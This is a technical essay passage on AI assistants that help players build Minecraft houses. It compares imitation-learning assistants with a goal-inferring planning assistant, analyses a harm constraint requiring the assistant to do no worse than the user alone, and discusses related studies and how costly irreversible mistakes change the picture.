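One imitator copies a person who builds alone. Laidlaw and colleagues had the network that copied people build 10,000 houses alone, then trained a second network to predict the builder's next action without seeing the blueprints. The resulting assistant works like code autocomplete, building when it is confident about what the player would do next and otherwise doing nothing.

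The other imitator copies a human helper. It started from the first imitator and learned from the nine sessions in which the experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the imitator that built the most.

The collapse objection concerns an assistant that copies how the user builds alone, because the constraint's baseline is what she would do by herself. But the copy doesn't have the user's blueprint. An assistant that could reproduce her choices exactly would amount to a second builder as good as she is. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by imitating her without the blueprint.

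### Results with the simulated player

The table gives the results with the most realistic simulated player. "Player's actions" counts only the blocks she places or breaks.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Net share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Copies a person building alone | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
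| Infers the goal and plans | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The planning assistant saved the player 66 actions, or 27%, while the imitators saved her four or five. She also completed 2.6 percentage points more of the house with the planning assistant than alone, but that difference is about as large as its margin of error.

Laidlaw and colleagues don't report mistakes separately. The last column subtracts wrong blocks from right ones, so in a house of a hundred blocks, 26% could mean 27 right and one wrong, or 35 right and nine wrong. The planning assistant also had an advantage because it was tested with the same simulated player it had trained with, though a study with real people removed that advantage.

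### Sixteen real players

Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it once alone, once with the planning assistant, once with the imitator of the human helper, and once with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants to balance out learning from repetition, and the researchers didn't tell them which assistant they had. None of the assistants, including the human, had seen the houses before.

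On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, the planning assistant's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the planning assistant than alone. They praised how it learned from corrections, and said the imitator was no help at all. In one of the videos Laidlaw and colleagues published, the planning assistant builds a wall one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps her remove the rest.

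The human helper's rating complicates the case against imitation, because a perfect copy of that helper would presumably have scored 4.0 too, well above the planning assistant's 3.1. The imitator scored 1.7 partly because it had only nine sessions to learn from. The gap between 1.7 and 3.1 therefore combines what is lost by imitating with what is lost by imitating badly, and the study can't separate the two. It also didn't test the copy of a lone builder with real people.

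### Comparisons in other tasks

A similar gap appears in simulated cooking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR, which keeps several guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user.

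The simulated users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model fine-tuned to mimic an assistant who knew the preferences satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Part of REVOIR's lead came from descriptions of other users in its prompt. Without those descriptions, it satisfied about half of the preferences, still more than the imitator.

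In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a goal-inferring helper on household tasks in a simulated home. Twelve participants worked 19.7% faster with it than alone, but the study did not compare it with an imitator. In tests with simulated users, the speedup was 19.1% when the helper kept several guesses about the goal and 10.3% when it committed to the most likely one. A helper that pursued goals at random slowed the user by only 2.2%, so wrong guesses did little harm in that environment.

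Robotics researchers also use both approaches. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes systems that learn how experts move, then steer a person's commands towards those movements. These systems can help without identifying the person's goal, but they don't plan a sequence of subtasks for her. They also imitate an expert, who may perform far better than she does.

### What the constraint would have permitted

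Nobody required the planning assistant to do no worse than the player would alone. It would have met that requirement in simulation if judged in advance and on average, because the player finished at least as much of the house with much less work. If she instead judged each action as it happened, with the blueprint in front of her, she would reject every wrong block. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so it could be sure of complying only by building nothing or asking her first.

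Kosoy's inequality could lead to a third conclusion. If we treat each blueprint as a separate universe, gains on one house can't offset losses on another. The average completion rose by 2.6 percentage points. An assistant that gained four points on 90% of houses and lost ten on the rest would produce that average, with an expected shortfall of 0.01. So would one that gained seven points on 80% of houses and lost fifteen on the rest, but its expected shortfall would be 0.03. Only the first assistant would satisfy a bound of 0.01. The published averages don't show which example is closer to the actual results.

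The constraint is also easy to satisfy in this game because the player and the assistant act at the same time. Suppose a player places 50 correct blocks in 100 steps and spends the other steps moving around. In 50 steps, an assistant places 16 correct blocks and four wrong ones, a net gain of 12. Together they reach 62, so even a clumsy assistant improves on what she would do alone. If they had to share a keyboard, as in Kosoy's work, the assistant's 50 steps would replace 50 of hers. She would place only 25 correct blocks, and the pair would reach 37, fewer than the 50 she would place alone.

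This also means the Minecraft results don't test the collapse proof, which assumes the assistant has only the user's options. Two builders can do things in one step that one builder can't. The planning assistant knows nothing about the house that the player doesn't, so if it shared a keyboard with a player who already built as well as possible, it could save her effort but couldn't improve the result.

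### When mistakes can't be undone

A wrong block lowers the score by one point, and anyone can break it in one action, so the assistant can act when it is only slightly more than 50% sure. If a wrong block destroyed work worth a hundred points, the assistant would have to be about 99% sure. It also couldn't learn the right height of a wall by building it too high and waiting for a correction.

A larger penalty for mistakes could reverse the ranking. Suppose the planning assistant places 35 correct blocks and nine wrong ones, while an imitator places three correct blocks and makes no mistakes. With a penalty of one point per mistake, the planning assistant wins by 26 to 3. With a penalty of four points, it scores −1 and loses. But if it places 27 correct blocks and one wrong one, it also scores 26 under the one-point penalty, and it stays ahead until the penalty reaches 24 points. Without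 a separate count of mistakes, nobody can tell how large the penalty would have to be for the imitator to win. An assistant trained with the larger penalty would also behave more cautiously, so its advantage over an imitator might shrink but wouldn't necessarily disappear.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the best behaviour can depend heavily on whether users can correct mistakes. They tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, first with its answer final and then with the user able to correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions and often answered straight away, because a wrong answer would prompt the user to explain what she meant. An assistant that had learned this habit would be dangerous in a task where its first wrong action could not be undone.

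### Measuring the price of the constraint

In simulation, the planning assistant built a net 26% of the house, and the assistant that copied a lone builder built about 2%. If the constraint did reduce the planning assistant to that kind of imitation, its contribution would fall by up to 24 percentage points. To measure the actual loss, researchers would need to train a third assistant that plans in the same way but has to satisfy the constraint. The loss would be only two points if this assistant built 24% of the house, but 22 points if it built 4%, which would make the objection nearly right.

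The experiment would have to record each player's solo performance on each house, count right and wrong blocks separately, and repeat the training with several values of the tolerated loss ε. To learn about irreversible tasks, researchers could make some blocks unbreakable and have the player and the assistant take turns. The constraint relies on the user's beliefs, but the blueprint measures only how well players really did, so researchers would also have to ask players beforehand how well they expected to do with and without the assistant.

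*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) makes a similar measurement for a simpler kind of help: systems that narrow down the possible labels for an image before a person chooses one. Such a system does harm when someone who would have chosen correctly alone chooses wrongly with its help. Every system that narrowed the choice did some harm, and there was a trade-off between avoiding harm and improving accuracy. The most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 0.01, so a designer who enforced that limit would have had to accept a less accurate system.
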